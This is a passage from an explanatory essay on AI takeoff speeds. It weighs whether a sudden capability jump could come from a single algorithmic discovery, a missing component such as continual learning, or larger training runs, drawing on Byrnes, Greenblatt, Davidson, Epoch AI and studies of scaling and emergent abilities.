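Some people go further and suspect that general intelligence is simple, perhaps a single algorithm. A simple algorithm should take only a few steps to find, and if it is also very valuable, each step should bring a large gain. AI Impacts collected the usual reasons for thinking intelligence is simple: evolution produced human intelligence relatively quickly, a wide range of intellectual work might require little beyond the mental moves needed for Go, and deep learning might already be the algorithm, needing only more hardware and adjustment.

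AI Impacts was unconvinced, because society has invented many simple things and large jumps are still rare. By 2018 it had verified only around five cases, in all of technology, of a single advance worth more than ten years of earlier progress. Even if simple inventions cause jumps unusually often, any particular one would still be unlikely to cause one. AI Impacts would find the argument compelling if there were strong reason to think that intelligence is simple even by the standards of other inventions, and if simple inventions had caused jumps that its search missed.

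This reply addresses simplicity but not value. Most simple inventions do one job, and something nearly as good usually existed before them. A method that could learn any job would be far more valuable than a typical simple invention, and the record contains nothing very similar.

AI Impacts also considered the idea that AGI can't exist in a poor but working form, just as half a word processor is useless. It replied that humans are a counterexample, since they have general intelligence but fall well short of the ideal. This shows that weaker general intelligence is possible, but not that developers will build it on the way to something stronger.

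### Byrnes's brain-like AI

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes combines both arguments in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), which describes a takeoff that would be very sudden even if AI did no AI research. He believes that AGI will come from a different kind of AI, one that learns the way the human brain does, and that language models will never reach it, however far developers scale or adjust them.

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the outer part of the brain. It consists of about 100 million repeating units, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". The brain's design has to fit in a fairly small genome. Eight billion people have brains of this design, and they can found companies, do physics or operate a new kind of robot without anyone redesigning the brain for each task. Nobody knows how the cortex works,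 so at least one very powerful learning method has yet to be discovered.

Byrnes attaches numbers to what would follow:

- **Research.** Between 0 and 30 person-years of work would separate the first impressive results from superintelligence. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario based on language models, the same distance takes millions of person-years.
- **Time.** This would take two years at most. At the other extreme, a single training run could pass both points within the same week.
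- **Compute.** One consumer graphics card could train a human-level system. The training would use about a thousandth of the compute that went into GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model of 2023.

Byrnes expects so little work at the end because of how such a system would learn. Language models imitate human writing, which makes them useful early but, in his view, limits them to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would have to learn language and reasoning largely on its own, as AlphaZero learned chess. Byrnes argues that any missing part that kept it from superintelligence would also keep it from doing anything language models can't do, so it would attract little attention until it was almost finished. This argument is about a missing component, while the "simple core" argument is about a single algorithm.

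Byrnes explains how his view differs from most accounts of a fast takeoff with a formula from Bostrom:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort put into improving AI, and recalcitrance is how hard AI is to improve. Most people who expect a fast takeoff think optimization power will rise sharply once AI joins the research. Byrnes thinks recalcitrance will be very low after the discovery, so an ordinary amount of human effort would be enough for a fast takeoff. AI might then do AI research as well, but that would only shorten the last part of the takeoff.

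### Objections to a sudden discovery

With so much money at stake, one would expect somebody to have found such a method already if it existed. Byrnes concedes that potentially very profitable technologies seldom have sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier. He offers wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions as exceptions. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that was then unsolved despite a million-dollar prize.

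That example now counts against another part of Byrnes's argument, because AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. He expected language models to help find the new method only as ordinary research tools do, like a search engine or a programming library. If AI can help solve problems that hard, it might also discover a better way to learn. The takeoff would then have begun with AI improving AI, so it would not be a case of fast takeoff without self-improvement.

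Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, gave the most detailed reply, in a comment on Byrnes's post. He expects a weaker version of any new method to come first, and developers to combine it with language models, so that it continues the existing trend or changes it somewhat. A method with a simple core can also take a long time to develop. Greenblatt thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but they took many years of research to reach their present level.

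Byrnes doubts that the two methods would combine well. A person who hears a puzzling remark asks what it means, whereas a system that learns by imitation starts repeating it in similar situations. He thinks that adding imitation learning to a brain-like system would hinder its understanding. Greenblatt answers that people do learn from other people's behaviour, and that developers would look for a way to use the enormous supply of human data even if the brain doesn't use it that way.

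The disagreement matters most for compute. Greenblatt expects the first working versions to be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. Someone would then be running these versions on a huge cluster, and automating large parts of AI research with them, more than a year before anybody could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Judging from Go, he estimates that going from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times more compute.

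How long a 300-fold increase in compute takes depends on how much the first version uses. If it runs on one graphics card, its developers can rent 300 the same day. If it already fills the world's largest cluster, and compute grows fourfold a year, the increase takes about four years. So Byrnes's takeoff requires the new method to be efficient almost from the start. He argues that researchers will have made it efficient while it is still a toy, because they won't want to wait a year for a training run. That is plausible for ordinary programming improvements, but less so for an inefficiency that comes from not yet understanding how the brain learns.

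Another commenter argued that evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, so it must have assembled the brain from many separately useful innovations. If there were about 20 of them, developers might have a crude general AI after finding a few and still need a lot of work to find the rest. A third person replied that engineers developed the steam engine gradually from cruder machines that worked, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may get no motion until the last piece is in. Researchers who copy the brain needn't follow evolution's order, so the brain's gradual history doesn't rule out an AI that suddenly works once the last piece is added. That history does show that useful intermediate designs exist, and firms that want to earn money along the way have a reason to look for them.

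### Continual learning as a test case

Many people see continual learning as the main thing current language models lack. It means learning steadily from experience without losing existing knowledge, as a new employee does over the first few months in a job. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, explains why this is hard for models. A model's knowledge lies in its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly one unit in the network affects another. Developers adjust the weights during training and normally leave them fixed after release. If they later train the model on something new, the changes can overwrite old knowledge. Researchers first observed this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in tiny networks more than 35 years ago. In the brain, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and fairly separately, while the neocortex changes slowly.

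In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that nobody would solve within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed. Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, said there was some evidence that the problem was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

Continual learning could cause the kind of jump that the missing-component argument describes, if Patel is right about how important it is and Douglas is right about how soon it will come. The rest of the system is already very capable, and this single addition would let it learn any job by doing it. Copies might also pool what they learn.

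Progress so far has been partial. In late 2025 Google presented a training method called Nested Learning and a prototype, Hope, in which some parts of the network change quickly and others slowly. Hope did better than a standard Transformer on tests of language modelling and common-sense reasoning. But the IBM engineer Gabe Goodhart says in the company's article *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that the results don't resolve the problem of forgetting. He also warns that a model that keeps learning may behave differently for each user, making it harder to secure and to trust.

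Researchers at MIT made another partial advance. Geeky Gadgets' *Why AI Models Forget & How MIT Fixed It With Knowledge Retention* describes a method in which one copy of a model acts as teacher and another as student while the model learns a new task. The method reduces forgetting but does not eliminate it, and it needs more compute than ordinary training. In March 2026, according to The Indian Express's *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*, Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik argued that AI systems still stop learning once their developers release them, and depend on engineers to retrain them when conditions change. They proposed a design with one system that learns from observation, another that learns from action, and a third that controls when each is used.

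Forgetting was still an active research problem that autumn. In September 2026, *强化学习大本营新作*, an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone, presented a new University of Alberta method for AI that learns a series of tasks by trial and error. Douglas's prediction still had a few months left, and a company could have had something better that it hadn't published. But the published work looks more like gradual progress on the problem than a search for one missing component.

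Developers also have substitutes for the missing part. They can give a model notes from earlier sessions, let it search a company's documents, or release a retrained version every few months. Lengthening the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, lets it learn a good deal about a task without any change to its weights. Each substitute makes the missing part less of a bottleneck, so a full solution would add less. A jump remains possible if the substitutes fail at something important, such as mastering a skill that takes months of practice and that nobody can write down. The better the rest of the system had become, the larger the gain would then be, as in the example of the ten scores.

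### The mathematics of lumpiness

Whether one discovery is likely to dominate depends on lumpiness, the degree to which total progress comes from a few large innovations and not from many small ones. A simple measure is the share of the largest innovation in the total. If n innovations have sizes X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ, that share is

largest share = max(X₁, …, Xₙ) ÷ (X₁ + … + Xₙ)

If the sizes of n innovations are independent draws from one probability distribution with a finite average, their total grows in proportion to n. The largest innovation grows more slowly than n, though it does grow, because more draws give more chances of an exceptional one. Its share of the total therefore shrinks towards zero as innovations accumulate.

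The Pareto distribution, which economists use for very unequal quantities such as wealth, shows where this stops being true. In this distribution, the chance that an innovation is larger than x is

P(X > x) = (m ÷ x)^α

where m is the smallest possible size and α is the tail exponent. A low exponent means that giant innovations are fairly common. Among n innovations, one can expect about one to be larger than m × n^(1/α), so the largest is usually around that size.

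When α is above 1, the average is finite and the largest innovation's share of the total falls roughly in proportion to n^(1/α − 1), where n is the number of innovations. With α = 2, the largest of 100 innovations typically makes up about 6% of the total, and the largest of 10,000 about 0.6%. With α = 1.2, the same hundredfold increase in the number of innovations only about halves the share.

When α is below 1, the average is infinite, and the largest innovation's share of the total doesn't shrink however many innovations there are. For large n, the total is on average 1/(1 − α) times the largest. With α = 0.5, the total is only twice the largest, so one innovation typically matters about as much as all the others together.

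Physical limits cap every gain in AI, so the average size of a breakthrough can't be infinite. But sizes can still follow a distribution with an infinite average over the whole range that matters in practice. The result for finite averages also gives little reassurance if only four breakthroughs remain, because the largest one's share of the total becomes small only when there are many innovations. And the calculation doesn't apply to a missing component, because it adds up independent sizes, while the value of a missing component depends on the rest of the system.

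### How large have algorithmic innovations been?

The best evidence on the sizes of innovations comes from the training of language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures innovations by the compute they save. An innovation worth a factor of two lets a developer reach the same performance with half the compute. Because these factors multiply, each innovation's share of total progress has to be calculated from the logarithm of its factor.

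An earlier estimate had put the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000 times. To find out where it came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed modern features from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. For most features, removal less than doubled the compute needed. They also compared Transformers with LSTMs, the most common networks for language before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM at this scale, but the measured gain was only 7.9 times, so the benefits of the innovations partly overlapped. If the innovations had been missing gears, the combined gain would have been larger than the separate gains suggested.

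The advantage of the Transformer over the LSTM grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues put it at about 77 times at 2017 compute levels and extrapolated it to 352 times at 2023 levels. From 2022, developers also corrected the balance between model size and training data, which gave another factor of 3.7. All the other innovations they counted gave a combined factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, the three factors come to about 3,360, and the Transformer accounts for 72% of that on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress has been more punctuated than the usual smooth exponential curves suggest.

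Progress was very lumpy, with the Transformer making up 72% of the study's total, which covers roughly eight innovations. If eight sizes came from an exponential distribution, in which very large values are rare, the largest would make up 34% of the total on average and would reach 72% only about once in a thousand cases. But eight innovations are far too few to show whether the tail exponent is below 1, and counting the Transformer as one innovation, though it combined several ideas, makes progress look lumpier. Including the small innovations that the study left out would not change the picture much. Even if the true total was 22,000 times, the Transformer would account for 59% of it.

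Everything else in the reconstruction adds up to an efficiency gain of about 23% a year. At that rate, the Transformer's 77-fold gain would have taken 21 years, which is a substantial jump by AI Impacts' method. But developers care about what they can achieve with efficiency and compute combined, and the compute used for notable models was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 77-fold gain was worth about three years of progress. The most important known innovation in language modelling was therefore a very large step in efficiency but a moderate one in overall progress. It also took several more years of scaling before language models affected the economy much.

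These figures depend on a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters (adjustable weights), thousands of times fewer than leading models had by 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the measured difference in scaling by 25% in either direction, the Transformer and the new balance of data still produced most of the gain. They couldn't rule out that better settings would have helped the LSTM, and they didn't test improvements in training data. Their study ends in 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

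An innovation whose advantage grows with scale can look unremarkable or even harmful in a small test, so a developer might be surprised by how well it works in a large run. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the importance of such innovations as weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is a poor guide to how much is still to come.

Progress within a single design looks much smoother. The NanoGPT speedrun is an open competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on eight graphics chips. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026. Over that time, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31. The average record made training less than 5% faster.

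Most of the gain came from ideas that METR rated shallow, such as updating a software library, or moderate, meaning that they took some expertise to adapt. Together these made training about 21 times faster, which is 89% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Deep ideas and breakthroughs added only a factor of about 1.5. When the ideas are grouped by origin, those that contestants took directly from existing papers and software contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work 3.0, and new inventions 1.6. One invention was Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights that the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later adopted.

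The competition has some bias towards small steps. Contestants began with an outdated model, so much of the early progress was catching up with published research. METR warns that failed ideas leave no record and that tricks for a small model may not work on a large one. More importantly for takeoff, everyone started from a Transformer and improved it. A 2016 contest to build the best LSTM would probably have produced a similar series of small gains, and nobody could have predicted from them that Transformers would soon replace LSTMs.

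Byrnes (2026) draws a different lesson from such evidence. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he estimates that better core algorithms, excluding the Transformer itself, have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018. As a check, he looks at nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 and costs about 600 times less to train. He guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, technical optimizations for 2.5 and better data for 8. If researchers get close to a new method's limit soon after they discover it, little work remains before the method reaches full power, as his scenario requires.

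The estimate only partly supports him. Language models improved enormously after 2018, even though their core algorithms changed fairly little, because developers spent years adding compute and data. If a new method needed large amounts of either, its takeoff would be gradual too, even if researchers perfected the algorithm quickly. Byrnes expects it to need very little of either, but he bases that on his understanding of the brain, and the history of language models can't confirm it.

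## Larger training runs

A developer might get a sudden jump in capability with no new idea, by training an existing kind of model on a much larger scale. For that to happen without self-improvement, either usefulness has to rise much more steeply than compute at some point, or one developer has to increase its compute far faster than usual.

The measure that improves most regularly with scale is the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of text. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the usual formula:

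L(N, D) = e + a ÷ N^α + b ÷ D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and researchers fit the other values to experimental results. The constant e is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink smoothly as the model and its data grow, and each doubling brings a smaller gain than the last. Since the formula has no jumps, any jump in what models can do has to come from how the loss relates to performance on the work people want done.

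### From reliable steps to long tasks

In many jobs, one mistake in a long chain of steps spoils the result. If a model succeeds at each step of a 100-step task with probability p and never corrects a mistake, it completes the task with probability p^100.

| Success per step | Success on the 100-step task | Length at which success falls below half |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
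| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

The model would go from useless to fairly dependable at the whole task, while tests of single steps would show a gain of nine percentage points and then one of less than a point.

The last column comes from a formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, where Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) work out the longest task a model can complete with a given chance of success s:

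length = ln s ÷ ln p

When mistakes are rare, halving them doubles the length of task a model can complete. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests of short tasks can make progress seem to be slowing while the economic value of models is growing fast.

The change is less abrupt than the table makes it look, because each row has ten times fewer mistakes than the one above. To go from 10% to 90% success on any long task, a model has to make about 22 times fewer mistakes per step. METR measures the length of software tasks, in skilled human time, that models can complete half the time. In early 2025 it found that this length was doubling about every seven months, and in November 2026 about every 3.6 months. If the mistake rate halves as quickly as this length doubles, success on a given task rises from 10% to 90% in about two and a half years at the older pace and 16 months at the newer one.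 That is quick, but a firm that tried the task every few months would see the success rate rising.

Useful tasks also vary in length. If they were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10 steps to 10,000, each tenfold drop in mistakes would make roughly another third of the tasks possible. Total usefulness would then grow steadily, even though the success rate on each task rose steeply. Overall usefulness would jump only if much of the valuable work became possible at about the same time.

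Real models also don't make mistakes at a constant rate. To measure this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached. On every turn a model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models had almost perfect accuracy on the first step. Yet even the best model, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking.

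Part of the trouble was that mistakes led to more mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models did worse on later turns. Reasoning before answering fixed this, but making the models larger didn't. The language model DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage four steps in one turn without reasoning, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed over 100, and GPT-5 managed over 2,100. So the most abrupt improvement in the study came from a change in how developers trained and used a model, without making it larger.

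Recent models still have trouble with long tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for working 3D worlds, and scores fall as the number of steps grows. With 13 steps, GPT-6 Astra and a version of Claude Fable 5.1 with coding tools scored about a fifth as high as on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra's scores fell much less when it worked through OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. As with reasoning, longer tasks became possible without a larger training run.

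### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

The best-known evidence for sudden gains from scale is in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). The paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend from the smaller models. It lists dozens of examples. On a test of simple arithmetic, the scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 calculations. The scores of Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10^23.

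In one case, researchers suspected a flaw in a model's design when the problem was a lack of scale. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers thought this might be because it processes text in only one direction. Google's PaLM also processes text in one direction, but it was trained with about eight times as much compute and did better than chance.

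A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose the chance of getting one token (a word, part of a word or a digit) right rises smoothly with the number of parameters N. If an answer counts only when all L of its tokens are right, then

accuracy ≈ exp(−L × (c ÷ N)^k)

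where c and k are positive constants. For long answers, this stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two metrics. One required an answer to match the target exactly, and the other gave credit only if the model rated the correct option most likely. When the researchers rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the jumps in performance became smooth curves. Testing with more questions showed that even the small models got some sums completely right. The researchers also produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a harsh enough metric.

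The formula roughly predicts a well-known jump in accuracy on three-digit addition. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports accuracy of 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. The jump from 8% to 80% came with a more than 13-fold increase in size. Fitting the formula to the two smaller models predicts about 72% for the largest. This is only a rough check, because the prediction would be 56% if the smallest model's true score were 2%. Still, steady improvement on each digit explains most of the jump.

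Berti and colleagues think the reply went too far. If a model adds 4,237 and 5,487 and gets 2,724, it has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000, so counting tokens is a strange way to measure arithmetic skill. Performance on a few tasks, including French-to-English translation, also jumped under metrics that gave partial credit. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact matching could disguise gradual gains, but pointed out that this doesn't explain sudden gains on many classification tasks.

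For takeoff, the relevant metric is often one that gives no partial credit. An accounts department, for example, can't use sums in which only four out of five digits are correct. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that many sudden gains are foreseeable with the right metric, but a foreseeable gain can still change the economy quickly.

### Are sharp gains real and predictable?

Later experiments support parts of both positions. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) followed models of different sizes through training and found that performance on some tests stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain value. This threshold remained when accuracy was replaced with smoother metrics, such as the probability a model gave to the correct answer.

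*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) found that luck plays a large part in whether a model learns a skill. The researchers trained hundreds of small Transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training data. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, those that had learned to add longer numbers and those that hadn't, with few in between.

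The share of successful models rose gradually with size. But researchers usually train only one model of each size, so their charts can show a sudden leap or a steady climb depending on the random seed. There was also a real threshold at three layers, where successful models first appeared, well before the size at which most seeds succeeded.

Zhao and colleagues partly reset a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and retrained it 80 times on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. They found the same two groups, with some copies relearning how to answer in the required format and others not. The groups remained distinct under a continuous measure of loss. A version with three times as many parameters relearned the format every time.

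If this holds for the largest models, a developer could get an important ability by chance while a rival with an equally large model misses it. The rival might then get it on the next attempt or with a slightly larger model, so the lead could be short. The evidence comes from very small networks and one that was partly reset. Testing this on leading models would mean training hundreds of them, which would cost far too much.

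Irregular scaling is common, and much of it does not involve breakthroughs. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, performance got worse, rose and fell, was too noisy to predict, showed no trend, or suddenly improved. The pattern could also change with the set-up. Results on a test of common sense rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another that used different model designs and test formats.

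Gains from scale look smoother across large numbers of models. Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang analyzed two sets of public models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569, and found no sharp transition of the kind associated with emergent abilities on any of 12 benchmarks. This is weaker evidence against jumps than it seems, because the models varied in design and training method, and averaging over them could hide a sudden gain within one family. It does suggest that sudden gains rarely occur at the same scale across models.

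Researchers therefore have good evidence of sharp gains on particular tasks, but no dependable way to predict them all. A takeoff would need many important abilities to improve sharply together. That could happen if they all depended on one underlying ability, such as staying reliable over long tasks, but no experiment so far has shown this happening.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Evolution seems to provide a case in which a modest increase in size led to a large gain in capability. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure, yet only humans have built cities and nuclear reactors. If a threefold increase did that, a moderately larger AI system might also be vastly more capable than the one before it. In a related argument, AI Impacts says that brain size is somewhat correlated with intelligence among people, and that fairly small differences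 in intelligence seem to matter a lot for work such as developing new theories in physics.

Christiano answered in *Takeoff speeds* that evolution hardly selected chimpanzees for technology, science or passing on culture, even though simple changes might have made them much better at all three. AI developers, however, are always trying to make their systems more useful, so they should find such improvements while the systems are still weak. AI Impacts makes the same point and concludes that, with the right selection, a brain the size of a chimpanzee's could be humanlike but somewhat worse.

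In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo called this the "changing selection pressures" argument and thought that people had accepted it with too little scrutiny. The main dispute in the discussion of his post was whether human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for cultural ability all along. One reader thought it obvious that simple changes to chimpanzees could make them far better at accumulating culture, since humans had evolved somehow. Christiano can accept that, but his argument also requires the changes to work fairly well in a smaller brain.

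Hanson gives most of the credit to culture. Once people could reliably copy ideas, each generation could build on what earlier ones had learned. Humans have had brains of about the modern size for hundreds of thousands of years, but farming is only about 12,000 years old, so most human achievements came without further brain growth.

The AI researcher Quintin Pope applied a similar idea to AI in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Before culture, most of what an animal learned during its life died with it. Once humans could pass this knowledge on, they could improve far faster than evolution had improved them. Pope argued that language models won't get a similar speedup, because they learn from humanity's accumulated writing from the start.

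In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky answered that natural selection shaped human brains for tasks like chipping flint handaxes and outwitting other people, yet the same brains could also build nuclear plants. Selection produced those brains by adding fairly few genes to an ape that had only ape skills. He concluded that some small design changes must add a great many abilities at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. He also complained that Christiano had no worked-out account of how brain improvements turn into abilities, and had only pointed out that the circumstances were different before going back to assuming that progress is smooth.

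Yudkowsky is right that different selection doesn't guarantee smooth progress. Humans show that a fairly small change to a brain can open up a very wide range of abilities, but not that developers will come across such a change suddenly, with nothing similar but weaker before it. Language models are the best test so far, and they favour Christiano. Unlike any animal, they could hold a conversation and write simple programs while they were still far below human level at most work, and larger versions got better at the same things. But language models learned from human writing, so an AI that had to develop these abilities by itself might follow a path more like the one Yudkowsky describes.

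### Davidson's estimates

Davidson's forecast of a takeoff lasting about three years depended on how much compute separates AI that could readily do 20% of mental work from AI that could do all of it. He measured the gap in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as additional compute. His best guess in 2023 was a factor of 10,000, but he thought the gap could be far smaller.

One reason was the comparison with chimpanzees, which perhaps couldn't do 20% of human work even if evolution had selected them for it. If so, the whole step might require only a threefold increase in model size. Developers usually increase the data in proportion, so this would take about ten times as much training compute. Davidson also extrapolated from the correlation between brain size and IQ among people, which suggested that tripling brain size might add about 60 IQ points.

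He gave another reason, unrelated to brains. The tasks in a job depend on one another, so it is hard to hand a fifth of them to AI without reorganising the rest. Firms usually take decades to reorganise in this way. If AI is improving quickly, a system that can do part of a job with little reorganisation may arrive only shortly before one that can do all of it.

There are also good reasons to expect a larger gap. AI is much better at some things than others, and its strengths, such as memory, speed and vast amounts of practice, might let it do 20% of tasks long before it can do the rest. Davidson notes that society may have automated over 80% of the mental tasks people did in 1700, when most worked in agriculture, without coming close to automating everything. He also estimates that language models would need about 10,000 times more compute to solve some benchmarks than others. Real jobs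 probably vary more than benchmarks do.

Davidson put the overall chance that this step takes less than a year at about 25%. Assuming no discontinuity, he put the chance at about 15% for less than a year and about 60% for less than five years. He stressed that these figures were not robust, and they depended heavily on how hard AGI is to build. If training AGI required about 100,000 times less compute than his median estimate, the chance of a takeoff within a year rose to about 40%.

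These figures include the effect of AI speeding up AI research. By the time AI could do 20% of all mental work, Davidson expected it to have made research at least 1.3 times as fast, and perhaps 1.8 times. In his simulations, automation made the whole takeoff about 2.5 times as fast. If that factor applied equally to every scenario, a takeoff that would last five years without AI's help would last two years with it. By Davidson's figures, the chance of a takeoff under two years is between 25% and 50%, so without AI's help, the chance of one under five years would also be in that range, instead of 60%. The chance of one under a year would fall from 25% to between 10% and 25%.

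A simpler calculation leaves out AI's contribution to research. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson said that training compute was growing about fourfold a year and that better algorithms were adding roughly another factor of 2.5, so effective compute was growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold gap takes four years to cross and a tenfold gap takes one. So if AI contributes nothing to research, a takeoff within a year requires either a gap about as small as the chimpanzee comparison suggests or a sudden increase in spending. Davidson thought such an increase was central to the fastest scenarios, with developers using a much larger share of the world's chips for training.

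Davidson also said in the talk that software progress could become ten times as fast after AGI, enough to make training 10,000 times as efficient in a year. That speedup would depend entirely on AI doing the research, so it is a case of recursive self-improvement.

### Could one developer leap ahead in scale?

The value of a leap in training compute depends on how fast compute is growing anyway:

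years of progress = ln(size of leap) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in training compute at fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a tenfold leap equals about 1.4 years of growth, compared with about 1.7 years at the often-cited rate of fourfold a year.

| Leap in training compute | Years of progress at fourfold growth | Years of progress at fivefold growth |
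|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 times | 5.0 | 4.3 |

AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial jump is ten years of progress at once. If compute grows fivefold a year, a developer would have to increase its compute almost ten-million-fold in one step to reach that threshold. A larger training run alone can't produce a jump in compute of that size, but it could still make a model much more useful if it happened to carry the model past an important threshold in ability.

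The largest training run of known size produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, and used about 5 × 10^26 calculations, according to Epoch AI. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing power equal to 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. If training uses 40% of the chips' peak speed, Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's run in about ten days, or do a run nearly 30 times as large in nine months. But if the largest runs grow fivefold a year, they should by now be almost ten times the size of Grok 4's, so the nine-month run would be only about three times as large as the current trend implies.

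Training runs can't keep getting longer, either. Their length has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020, and longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. It expects developers to reach that limit around 2027.

A developer could also take chips from its other work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to run models for customers and the other half for research and training. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments and much less to final training runs. A developer that normally used a tenth of its compute for its largest run could give one model ten times as much by using all of it. It would have to stop serving customers and running experiments for months,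 which would be very expensive and hard to hide.

Buying everyone else's chips wouldn't help much more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If it had taken over all the rest, its compute would have grown seven to ten times, equivalent to less than a year and a half of progress. Most of those chips already had other users, and training one model across hundreds of sites would have been difficult.

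Money imposes a similar limit. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Ten times that would be $500 billion, more than half of the world's yearly spending on AI chips and data centres, which was approaching $1 trillion, or almost 1% of world output. A government might pay for such an increase in an emergency, but it would still need enough chips. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, more slowly than training compute.

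Electricity and buildings take even longer to arrange. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and rivals can see it going up. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028, about two and a half times what Colossus 2 has now. On the current trend, training compute will have grown by a larger factor by then.

Leaps will become harder as the leading developers use more of the world's chips. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two developers start with 20% of the world's compute between them and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples. Within five years they have about 80%. Even if one of them then took over every other chip in the world, its compute would grow far less than tenfold. Epoch thinks such developers could keep quadrupling their compute only if total spending on AI hardware more than doubled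 every year, which would require AI to speed up economic growth dramatically.

A more general reason to doubt that scale will also bring a sudden jump is that, if more hardware brought unusually large gains, developers would already be using a great deal of it by the time they approached AGI. AI Impacts argues that it would be surprising if they left such a cheap way to improve unused until the end. For a jump to happen, the opportunity to make such large gains from hardware would itself have to appear suddenly.

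This argument was weaker when few people believed in scaling. In 2021, Yudkowsky described how an exciting result might persuade a company's board to put $100 million into scaling up a system that had cost little until then. Developers now spend hundreds of times as much, and most have been looking for returns to scale for years, so fewer large gains probably remain.

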